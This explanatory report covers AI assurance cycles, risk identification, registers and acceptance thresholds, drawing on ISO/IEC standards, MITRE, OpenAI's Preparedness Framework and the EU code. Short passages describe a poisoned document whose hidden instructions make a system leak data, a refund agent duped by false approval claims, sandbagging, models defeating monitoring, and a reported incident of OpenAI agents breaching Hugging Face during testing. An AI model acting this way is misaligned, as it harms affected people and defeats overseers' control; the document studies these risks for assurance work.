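# Risk identification and mitigation cycles in AI assurance: how evaluation results become go or no-go decisions

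## What an assurance cycle is

Assurance means producing evidence and arguments that justify confidence in a system's safety to the people who must make decisions about it, such as managers who can order a release, a regulator who can forbid one, or a customer considering a purchase. According to the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the term comes from accountancy and the aim is justified trust, meaning trust based on reliable evidence. An assurance cycle is the repeated process that produces this evidence. An organisation identifies what could go wrong with a system, tests it, compares the risk with a level set beforehand, adds safeguards where the risk is too high, and tests again. Each round ends in a decision to proceed, proceed with limits, or stop.

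*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies the accounting distinction between assurance and audit to AI. An audit examines outcomes for faults, usually after deployment. Assurance also covers the process behind those outcomes, continues throughout development, and involves working with the builders to reduce risk. Kim and colleagues count audits as a large element of assurance, so the distinction is not sharp.

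### The basic vocabulary

Most of the terms come from product safety. *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is advice from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) to people who write standards on how to deal with safety. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm to people's health, property or the environment. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The probability depends on how often people come into contact with the hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage.

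Suppose a hospital robot measures patients' vital signs 200 times a day and mistakes one patient for another once in 10,000 measurements, and a nurse catches nine in ten of these mistakes. The expected number of readings entered in the wrong patient's record is 200 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 0.002 a day, or about one every 500 days. This is the likelihood of the error, and its severity depends on what a doctor does with the wrong reading, which could mean a repeated measurement or a wrong treatment. Safety-critical industries commonly multiply severity by likelihood, according to the review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). This product is convenient, but it can be the same for a frequent nuisance and a rare death.

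A mitigation is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm. If the hospital adds a second identity check that misses one mistake in a hundred, the interval between wrong records grows from 500 days to 50,000, provided the new check fails independently of the others. The gain is smaller if the same dim corridor causes both the camera and the new check to fail. The risk that remains after mitigation is called residual risk. Some risk always remains, which is why ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and advise against the adjective "safe" where it adds no information, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", for example.

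Two professions use the word "evaluation" differently. For ISO/IEC, risk evaluation is the step that determines whether a risk exceeds the tolerable level, and it need not involve any testing. People who build AI models usually mean a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of virology questions or a simulated break-in to a computer network. The term "model evaluation" fits this testing sense. Risk evaluation in the ISO/IEC sense is a comparison with an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk, or a stand-in for it, that a system must not exceed if it is to proceed. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can publish dozens of model evaluations without ever making that comparison.

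A gate is a point in development or release that a system may pass only after an explicit decision. Without a gate, nobody has to act on test results.

### One turn of the cycle

Guide 51 contains one version of the cycle. The other standard account is ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, which offers guidelines for any organisation and any kind of risk. ISO rules out its use for certification. ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so a late product launch counts as a risk just as an injured user does. This is awkward in a release decision because it can lead an organisation to weigh the delay against the injury. Ziosi and colleagues therefore take the stages of their process from ISO 31000 but prioritise Guide 51 for the content, because they regard protecting human life and physical integrity as the main objective with frontier models,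 the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

The table combines the two procedures. Its details of ISO's steps come from the NSW Government's *Chapter 5*, a guide to ISO 31000 for public agencies in New South Wales, Australia.

| Step | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Set scope and criteria | The system, its intended use and its setting | The limits of the assessment and an acceptance criterion |
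| Identify | Likely users, intended use, foreseeable misuse | A list of hazards and of the events that could turn them into harm |
| Analyse | The list, test results, incident data, existing protections | An estimate of probability and severity for each risk |
| Compare | The estimates and the criterion | A finding for each risk: acceptable or not |
| Mitigate | The risks that exceed the criterion | A changed system |
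| Reassess | The changed system | The residual risk and any new hazards |
| Release or stop | The residual risk and the criterion | A decision, its conditions and a list of things to monitor |

The criterion is set before the results are in, because otherwise anyone who wants a release can pick a level that the results already meet. It is less clear who should set it. ISO/IEC base tolerable risk on the current values of society, whereas the NSW Government asks each agency how much risk it is prepared to accept relative to its own objectives. The two approaches can give different answers when the people who would suffer the harm gain nothing from the release.

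In ISO/IEC's procedure, identification starts with the users, including people who cannot judge a product's dangers. It covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use the supplier does not intend but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour. A supplier therefore cannot remove a hazard from the list by forbidding the behaviour in the manual.

The analysis has to cover how reliable existing protections are and what happens if they fail. ISO cautions that a control may not have the effect its designers assumed. ISO/IEC also point out that having few or no accidents does not necessarily imply a low risk.

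When a risk fails the comparison, NSW Government lets the agency reduce it, share it (through insurance, for example), or avoid it by changing or abandoning the objective. Ziosi and colleagues don't count transferring a risk as mitigation, which seems right for safety, because insurance changes who pays for the harm, but not how likely or severe it is. Avoiding the risk is the no-go decision. Guide 51 is less explicit about this option, since its written procedure ends with the instruction to reduce an intolerable risk until it becomes tolerable and doesn't specify what happens if no measure is enough.

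ISO/IEC set an order of priority for mitigation: changes to the design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Design features tend to keep working, while even good guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may ignore instructions. A measure against one risk can also create another, so reassessment has to go back to identification, not just repeat the failed test.

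According to the NSW Government, new legislation, new data or a major change in operating conditions can each restart the process after release. ISO/IEC also call for reviews of the tolerable level of risk itself, particularly when advances in technology and knowledge make a lower risk affordable. A product can therefore pass one year and fail some years later even though nobody has changed it.

### MITRE's process and the assurance plan

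*AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) adapts this procedure to AI. It comes from MITRE, a US organisation that runs federally funded research centres. Assurance here includes safety and whether the system does its job well. Each of the four steps in the process fills in part of an AI assurance plan, which developers, buyers, operators and regulators use throughout the system's life.

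1. **Discover assurance needs.** The team starts from the problem and the proposed system, and looks for what could go wrong, with evidence from similar systems as a guide. The plan gains a description of the system, testable requirements, and the names of those who carry out each assurance activity and those who approve its outcome.
2. **Characterise and prioritise risks.** Experts make rough estimates of severity and likelihood and rank the risks by their importance for the system's particular task. The ranking informs how much testing each risk gets. A first risk assessment goes into the plan.
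3. **Evaluate risks.** The team tests the components separately, then the whole system, then the system with users and in operation, and determines whether it meets the intended level of assurance. Both senses of "evaluation" sit inside this one step. The results complete the risk assessment.
4. **Manage risks.** The team applies mitigations, assesses the system again and records the residual risk. It also writes protocols for the time after deployment, which cover documentation, configuration, changes, incidents and other issues, monitoring, and verification.

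The protocol for changes is mainly what makes these steps a cycle, because it specifies which changes to the system or its surroundings may require the team to repeat the process. An engineer who wants to replace a component years later can use it to check whether the old evidence still holds, even if everyone who produced that evidence has left.

The plan informs the decision at the gate but does not replace it. In a government purchase, for example, a regulator authorises deployment based on the evidence. Robbins and colleagues expect some disagreement, because one party may accept a residual risk that another finds unacceptable.

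The hospital robot comes from one of their pilot studies. The two hazards that stood out in the first pass were that the robot could mistake one patient for another or get lost. The team rebuilt the software so that a mix-up would require several unlikely, independent failures at once, and added a separate indoor positioning system to check the robot's location. A second pass over the completed system found 58 relevant risks, and the added parts had introduced new failure modes. After tests offline, in simulation, on the robot and with human participants, the team judged the risks adequately controlled. This is the developers' own account, and it gives no failure rates. The pilot is decent evidence that the loop before release finds problems, but it didn't test the later half of the cycle, because the team drafted the post-deployment protocols without putting them into practice.

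A single test before release would have caught less. A test of the first design might have exposed the mix-ups and the navigation failures, but it could not have covered the failure modes that the repairs introduced. Testing only the finished robot would have delayed any redesign until it was most expensive. More generally, a test result describes one version of a system in one configuration. The cycle adds a criterion set before the test, an obligation to change the system or stop if it fails, and a rule for when the result no longer applies.

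### From safety engineering to AI developers

The idea is much older than its use in AI. The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, a definition it took from a 1986 guide. This definition presupposes that somebody has decided what is acceptable. ISO 31000 has a separate origin. According to Standards Australia and Standards New Zealand's *AS/NZS ISO 31000:2009* (2009), ISO set up a working group in 2005 with a 2004 Australian and New Zealand standard as its first draft, and the result appeared in 2009. The 2018 revision put more weight on iteration, and ISO now lists the standard for revision again. Risk management standards for AI existed by 2023, but they mainly address narrow systems, as Ziosi and colleagues observe. In November 2023 the countries at the UK's AI Safety Summit signed the Bletchley Declaration. According to the Department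 for Science, Innovation and Technology's summary, it recommended that firms test frontier models and measure, monitor and mitigate their potentially harmful capabilities. The policies that developers of such models have written since 2023 contain a recognisable version of the cycle, but most of them replace the level of risk with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that triggers required safeguards or a stop.

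### Why general-purpose models strain the cycle

Guide 51 begins with the likely users and the intended use, both of which are hard to state briefly for a general-purpose model. The summary edition of MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024) says that it is not particularly useful, "or even feasible", to try to assure AI in a general sense, and recommends assuring each application in its own setting. This is sensible advice for a hospital buying a robot, but it helps the developer of the underlying model much less, because the developer must decide on release before most of the applications exist. Robbins and colleagues suggest that the general risks of such models may already be well understood, and that only the risks of a particular task are not. Their view of the general risks seems optimistic for frontier models. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, and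 add that responsibilities become less clear once a customer trains a model further and becomes a producer as well as a user.

Abilities can also come to light after testing ends. What a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and which other systems it works with, and testers cover only the arrangements they think of. A customer who later connects a new tool or finds a better way of prompting may draw out an ability that the testers reported as absent, even though the model has not changed. In the older industries, a modification to the product is an obvious signal to reassess, but a frontier model may need reassessment because of a discovery by an outsider who has no reason to tell the developer.

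A new model can also arrive while its predecessor is still generating the evidence from use that the cycle relies on, so the developer decides about the new model with an incomplete record of the old one. The developer may be tempted to take a shortcut and assess only how much risk the new model adds compared with the old one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when the baseline moves with every release, the total risk can climb undetected even though each step looks small.

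## Identifying the risks to be tested

"The support bot might give away money" is a reasonable worry, but it is too vague to test because it leaves open who gets the money, how, and how much. A team can make it testable by splitting it into parts. Ziosi and colleagues, following ISO's vocabulary, define a source of risk as anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. Sources include hazards such as high voltage and things harmless in themselves, such as poor data or unclear responsibility. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances. The pathway is the chain of steps from the source through the event to the harm. An indicator is something a test can measure that rises or falls with the risk.

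Take an online shop whose AI agent answers customers and can refund up to €100 per order.

1. The source is an agent that can pay out money and that acts on text written by strangers.
2. The event is a refund that the shop's policy does not allow.
3. The pathway begins when a customer claims that a manager has already approved the refund. The agent cannot check this, believes it and orders the payment, which goes through because the agent's credentials are valid. The customer posts the wording on a forum, and others copy it until the weekly accounts reveal the loss.
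4. The harm is the shop's lost money, and perhaps delayed refunds for honest customers while the shop investigates.
5. The indicator is the share of ineligible requests that the agent pays in scripted conversations, where testers try false approvals, threats and hard-luck stories.

Suppose the agent pays 12 out of 1,000 scripted requests, or 1.2%. If the shop receives 1,000 similar attempts a month, at €40 each, it loses about €480. If the forum post brings 20,000 attempts, it loses about €9,600. The risk is twenty times larger, but the indicator is still 1.2% because it measures only one step of the pathway. The team needs a second indicator for the later step, such as the number of wrong refunds that go out before an alarm stops them.

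### Three ways of finding risks

The shop started with a risk someone had already identified. Engineers have several structured techniques for finding other risks, and each technique misses different kinds.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a design. For the refund amount, "no" covers the case where an entitled customer gets nothing, and "more" covers the case where the agent refunds a whole order because one item arrived broken. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation. This forces people to consider dull possibilities they would otherwise skip. However, the team can only identify deviations if it knows the intended design. The refund agent has a policy that defines this, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of parameters and normal values for "help the user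 with chemistry", so the guidewords are hard to apply.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts divide a system into elements and record in a table how each could fail, why, with what effect, and which controls exist. In the shop, the order lookup could time out or the refund tool could run twice. The language model also gets a row, but the entry can hardly be more specific than "produces a wrong answer". Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can calculate the reliability of a power network from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but that neural networks do not divide into parts in this way. FMEA can also miss harm that a model causes without malfunctioning, such as by giving a poisoner accurate instructions. I expect this second weakness to matter more for dangerous capabilities.

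The third approach starts from the harm and works backward. In a fishbone diagram, the unwanted event is the head of the fish and the possible causes are its bones, while a fault tree shows which conditions must combine to produce the event. The shop could suppose it had lost €50,000 in one weekend and ask what would have to be true for that to happen. One answer is that nobody had set a daily limit on refunds. An FMEA could easily miss this because it looks for ways that existing parts of the system can fail.

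Working backward finds causes only for harms that somebody has already named. Databases of past AI incidents can suggest harms to consider, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that many rely on voluntary reports, which may favour the cases that attracted the most attention over the most probable or severe. These databases also do not cover harms that have not happened before. The fishbone diagram is also poorly suited to risks that arise from non-linear interactions, such as competition between developers.

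### Two adaptations for general-purpose models

Wisakanto and colleagues replace the list of components with a list of "aspects". Three kinds of aspect describe where a risk can start: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, and its affordances, meaning the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act. The fourth, impact domains, describes what is harmed, such as people's privacy or public infrastructure. Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system while holding the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They also ask what happens if the system fails at something people want, and what happens if it succeeds at something they don't want. The second question covers the accurate instructions that FMEA misses.

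Assessors next consider how aspects combine. Cybersecurity knowledge, strong reasoning and privileged access to a network may be manageable separately but dangerous together. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because a list of 40 aspects has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors examine pairs, and recommend a catalogue of known and imagined threats for larger groups.

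Assessors then describe each candidate risk as a pathway with six elements. Their example is a poisoned document collection. The source is an AI system's ability to take in outside documents for later reference. The initial hazard is that an attacker can plant a document with hidden instructions. In the intermediate step, the system adds the document to its collection. The risk propagates when the system retrieves the document during a routine query and follows the instructions. The final hazard is that the system forwards sensitive data to an outsider, and the domain of harm is personal privacy. Assessors trace these pathways both forward and backward, so the backward trace can reveal gaps in the forward one.

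This method deliberately gives up depth for coverage, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems a good trade when identifying risks, because a missed risk won't be tested. The method still depends on the assessors' imagination, because the specific hazards at the lowest level of the taxonomy are only examples and assessors have to add their own.

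Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, put more weight on exploring the actual model. Developers first collect known risks from the literature. Internal and outside teams then carry out open-ended red teaming, attacking or probing the model without limiting themselves to predefined categories of risk. One example is the risk created by long context, a model's ability to read a great deal of text at once. A user could supply knowledge about biological weapons that the model did not learn in training, so a test of what the model already knows would understate the risk.

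The last step is risk modelling, which breaks each scenario into measurable steps and links the indicator to the harm. For instance, experts could judge which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. Success on that task would then indicate a specific increase in real-world risk, which an ordinary benchmark score doesn't, though the link is only as good as the experts' estimate. Most of this work doesn't need the finished model. Campos and colleagues want developers to do it before the final training run and leave measurement and open-ended red teaming until afterwards. Choosing indicators early also makes it less likely that a team under release pressure will pick them because they are quick to run.

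### The risk register

A risk register is the record in which an organisation keeps the risks it has found. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it should also record the scope and assumptions behind each finding, the method of identification, and changes over time. Existing controls go in too, with any evidence of how well they work. Campos and colleagues call for a risk owner, a person responsible for managing a particular risk. For the shop, an entry could contain the five parts above and the following details:

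| Field | Entry for the refund risk |
|---|---|
| Scope and assumptions | Refunds up to €100 per order; customers can send text only; no daily limit |
| Method of identification | Backward analysis from a large weekend loss |
| Existing controls | Weekly check of the accounts, which can reveal a loss up to seven days late |
| Risk owner | Head of payments |
| Change history | Version 2: added the copying of successful messages from forums |

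The assumptions are easy to leave out of an entry, but they will probably be its most useful part later. If the shop starts letting customers upload photographs, the entry will show that the tests covered only text. For frontier models, the controls field is the hardest to fill in, because many safeguards are recent and have little or no record of use in real conditions. An accurate entry will often have to state that nobody knows how well a control works.

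The register also needs a list of excluded risks. Campos and colleagues would let a developer leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and they want the reasons in writing.

### Which risks get regular tests

A developer of frontier models can't build thorough model evaluations for every entry, so it has to select. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models, contains five criteria. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention, as a "Tracked Category", if the risk is:

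- plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable, meaning that OpenAI can construct or adopt model evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- net new, meaning that people could not achieve the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021, for example;
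- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that the harm is immediate or that no feasible measure can prevent it from following.

Three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The refund agent does not qualify because its losses are many orders of magnitude below severe harm, so its risks are left to the shop and OpenAI's other safety work. The framework was still in use on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the higher of the framework's two cybersecurity thresholds.

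The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, starts with a wider range of risks. Companies that sign the code list possible systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Four risks require particular attention whatever else is on the list. ALLAI names three: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and offensive cyber capabilities. The fourth is harmful manipulation, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

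OpenAI's framework and the code differ on the fourth risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, and handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. A developer that signs the code, however, has to assess a closely related risk. OpenAI also tracks a risk only if it is shown to meet the criteria, whereas Campos and colleagues require a reason for leaving one out.

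### Does "measurable" exclude the wrong risks?

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework applies only to specific, named things that OpenAI can measure. How hard a risk is to measure has little to do with how dangerous it is. A risk could be left off the list because no good test for it exists, and its absence could then weaken the case for developing a test. The EU's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks as still in development even for the systemic risks that the EU code names.

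OpenAI keeps a second list, the Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. It includes long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, which means performing differently in safety tests than in real conditions. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these capabilities, and some already affect decisions. For example, if a model sandbags and OpenAI cannot overcome this in testing, it proposes to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. There is also a practical reason to require that capabilities be measurable, since a threshold that nobody can measure will never trigger a safeguard.

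I find this reply about half convincing. It answers the charge that OpenAI ignores whatever it can't measure, but a Research Category has no capability threshold and no deadline for setting one. Nuclear weapons are an awkward case because their severity is not in doubt, yet OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the research list. It did so partly because it cannot fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, which is a better reason because these barriers affect the risk itself.

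Even the second list leaves out persuasion, possibly for reasons other than measurability. The only technical explanation Mowshowitz could find was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He concedes that the requirement makes some sense, since society can deal with some harms after they begin. But he worries that persuasion may be hard to reverse because the people affected no longer want to reverse it.

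A better rule would keep plausible, severe risks in the register even when the indicator field is empty, and require whoever makes the go or no-go decision to choose how to handle the gap. Signing off an empty field is uncomfortable, so the risk would be much harder to overlook than if it had never been registered.

### Training, testing and internal use

A frontier model can cause harm before it has any customers, although most of the pathways above begin with a customer, a natural habit from product safety. During training, the model may act in environments with tools and network connections. Employees may then use it as an agent with access to the company's code and computers.

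Testing can be riskier than release in one respect, because the tested model may have fewer safeguards than the one customers get. To find out what a determined attacker could extract, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with its most capable settings and the best available supporting software. A risk register should give the test its own entry, with a capable model that has tools and few refusals as the source, an action outside the test environment as the event, and harm to whoever owns the systems it reaches. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

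The 2025 framework does address these stages. It covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance the capability frontier, and it requires safeguards during development for models at the higher "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal use, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, but notes that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against it. One reason to start with cybersecurity is that a model that can defeat monitoring could also disable the means of tracking every other risk. However, an internal agent could also do damage using only the permissions the company gave it.

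The EU code also applies before release. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats model evaluations as integral to the whole life of a model, and ALLAI lists a large training run among the major decisions that call for risk identification. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns containment to the research stage, alignment tests and close monitoring to internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale to external deployment. One capability may therefore need three entries in the register, because the people with access, the safeguards and the possible victims differ at each stage.

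## Setting the acceptable level of risk

In the refund example, 1,000 dishonest attempts a month cost the shop about €480. If the shop set a limit of €300 a month beforehand, the agent fails and somebody has to change it. If it set no limit, the head of payments can look at the result, decide that the loss is small for a business of this size, and approve the release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight.

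Even when the limit is fixed in advance, people who want the agent released have an incentive to underestimate the risk. With the limit set at €300, the easiest way to get the agent released is to predict fewer attempts. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or splitting a risk into stages and having different people estimate each stage, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the total.

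The criterion also needs a scope that specifies which harms count, where, over what period and through which causes. A 12-month period, for example, would suit a company's planning but would miss a biological weapon if it took several years to develop. The narrower the scope, the stricter the limit has to be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast). It later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, roughly the sum of the old limits. A company that split one risk into ten categories and kept the original limit for each would allow itself ten times the risk.

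### Limits stated as numbers

A risk threshold states the acceptable level directly, as a probability and severity of harm. The best-known figure comes from aviation. Koessler and colleagues report that a 1988 FAA advisory circular set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failure conditions that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. The limit applies to failures, not deaths, so it is the same for an aircraft carrying 20 passengers as for one carrying 300. At that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average.

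Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation treats a member of the public's risk of death from a nuclear plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 a year. If 10,000 people each faced a risk at the upper limit, one would die each year on average, compared with one each century at the lower limit.

A limit on individual risk doesn't cap total deaths, because a million people at the upper limit would mean 100 deaths a year. Many regulators therefore add a "societal" threshold for single accidents that kill many people, but they agree much less on these thresholds than on individual limits. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found acceptable probabilities from one in a million a year (for transporting dangerous substances in the UK) to one in 100 billion (for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland).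 The Dutch nuclear rule allows an accident with 10 deaths a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year and cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, so it permits fewer expected deaths from larger accidents.

These limits have less theory behind them than their precision suggests. Some regulators set them by comparison with risks people already accept, such as driving, or with competing industries, as US nuclear regulators did with coal. A few, mainly in shipping, weighed costs and benefits systematically. Most appear to have copied another industry or country. Copying is harder to justify for AI, because its benefits may not resemble those of any industry with an established limit.

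### As low as reasonably practicable

A single limit gives no reason to improve a system that already meets it. The principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) fills this gap, and regulators usually combine it with two numerical limits to make three bands. With the British nuclear figures, the bands look like this:

| Individual risk of death per year | What the operator may do |
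|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Not operate, whatever the benefits |
| Between the two limits | Operate, if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Operate, usually without further measures |

In the middle band, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For example, a filter might cost £3 million and prevent half a death, on average, over its working life. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £1 million, and the filter would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The operator may still have to install it under the British test, because a cost of three times the benefit is not obviously *grossly* disproportionate. There is no agreed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. A 1949 court ruling established the principle, and the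 Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, still wants each case argued on its circumstances.

Under British law, the duty to do what is reasonably practicable applies at every level of risk, so a cheap and obvious fix is still required in the lowest band. A risk in the middle band is ALARP only if the operator shows that further measures would cost too much. People often misunderstand both points. Critics call the ALARP principle vague and blame it for excessive caution. For AI, the burden a safeguard imposes may be harder to estimate than the risk it removes, because much of that burden consists of legitimate requests that the safeguard blocks.

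### Equivalence to an existing system

The French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "overall at least as good", sets the acceptable level of risk without a numerical threshold. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) describes it as prominent in European transport regulation, where it means that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A new signalling system, for example, would have to be at least as safe as the best one in service.

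Direct comparison suits an AI system that replaces an identifiable process. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that assessors often lack the correct answers they would need to score either the system or the process, because outcomes come late, cost too much to establish or are unknowable. The old process may never have been properly tested, since people assume by convention that it is safe. A direct comparison needs less information. A hospital that wants to replace a paper triage checklist could have doctors review only the patients whom the AI system and the checklist rank differently.

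Judging a new system against the one it replaces allows it to repeat the old system's faults. If a checklist misses one heart attack in ten, an AI system with the same miss rate will pass. Frontier models also have uses for which there is no old system to compare them with.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Aviation can base its risk estimates on many flight-hours, but frontier AI has little data from past incidents, so developers of frontier models mostly rely on capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues think this is reasonable for now, since testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how much harm will follow. But risk also depends on the number of malicious users, their skill and determination, and society's defences. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, similarly concludes that risk is not a property of the model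 alone, because it defines risk as the expected harm over a set period, which can change with the conditions of deployment.

Training compute is an even less direct measure of risk. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, as the EU's AI Act does at 10²⁵ operations.

Their main argument against capability thresholds chosen on their own is that these may permit very different levels of risk. A developer might demand safeguards for a cyber capability that adds two expected deaths a year and overlook a biological one that adds 200. Nobody would notice, because one threshold refers to hacking tasks and the other to laboratory skills. A risk threshold puts both into the same unit. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose to:

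1. set a tolerance in units of harm;
2. build a risk model that connects capabilities to that harm;
3. find the level of capability at which the harm would exceed the tolerance, and make this the capability threshold, with safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

Decisions about a particular model then depend mainly on the capability threshold. In 2024, most developers seemed to ask only whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe. A threshold that ignores how likely the catastrophe is can be too strict, for example when malicious users would have no access to the model.

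If risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release, it is unclear why anyone should trust them to set the threshold that decides it. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this objection and want the estimates to inform the threshold without determining it. A developer might keep its existing threshold because it has good reason to doubt the estimate, or because the capability has large benefits. This discretion leaves plenty of room for the motivated reasoning that fixed criteria are supposed to prevent. The stronger defence of using the estimates is probably that developers derive the threshold before anyone is waiting for a particular release, and that outsiders can dispute each input separately, which they can hardly do when a company simply announces a threshold.

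Progress since then has been slow. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published that November, still notes a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk and for linking capabilities to it.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator tolerates up to 5 additional expected deaths a year from a type of attack that a new model makes easier. The first step is to estimate the risk without the model, for which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. If there are 50 attempts a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success kills 100 people, the baseline is 50 × 0.01 × 100 = 50 expected deaths a year.

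The permitted rise in the probability of success is the tolerance divided by the deaths there would be if every attempt succeeded:

5 / (50 × 100) = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points.

The model may therefore raise the success rate from 1% to at most 1.1%. No realistic experiment could check this directly, because a study would need about 160,000 would-be attackers with the model and as many without it to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

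A risk model makes the problem more manageable by dividing the attack into steps. Suppose 20% of attackers acquire the necessary know-how, and 5% of those also complete the remaining steps, which gives the 1% above. If the model helps only with the know-how, the permitted rise for that step is 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 percentage points, from 20% to 22%. A study with harmless substitute tasks would still need about 6,500 people in each group to detect this rise. In practice, experts would have to judge which test score corresponds to a 2-point rise, and that score would become the capability threshold.

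The result depends heavily on the two figures for attempts and deaths, and for rare attacks nobody knows either of them well. If attempts could be anywhere between 10 and 200 a year, and deaths per success between 20 and 1,000, the same tolerance gives these answers:

| Attempts a year | Deaths per success | Permitted rise in success (percentage points) | Permitted rise in the know-how step (percentage points) |
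|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

With the same risk tolerance, a model that raises attackers' chance of acquiring the know-how from 20% to 70% is just acceptable in the first case, while practically any help is too much in the last. Each range would look modest for an expert estimate of something this rare.

Choosing the middle row can allow too much risk. If the three cases are equally likely, deaths would average 68,400 a year were every attempt to succeed, mostly because of the worst case. Keeping the expected number of added deaths at 5 then permits a rise of only 0.007 percentage points, about a fourteenth of what the middle row allows. This is one reason to add a safety margin, which Koessler and colleagues would make larger the more consequential and irreversible the harm.

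The calculation also holds only if the model does not attract new attackers. If it encouraged ten more people a year to try, with the success rate still at 1%, there would be 10 added deaths, twice the tolerance, even though no attacker had become more capable. As with the refund agent, testing capability alone would not reveal this increase.

Even so, the derivation seems worth doing because it shows which estimates the decision depends on. A developer whose only stated threshold is "significant help to novices" has also made assumptions about attempts and deaths, but nobody can tell what they are.

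### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The 5 deaths in the example are a marginal risk, the risk a system adds relative to a chosen baseline. There is a good case for judging models this way. A developer does not cause the attacks that would happen without its model, and a release decision should depend on what the release changes. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than total risk, according to Williams and colleagues. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a release adds little risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It would therefore reserve the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models.

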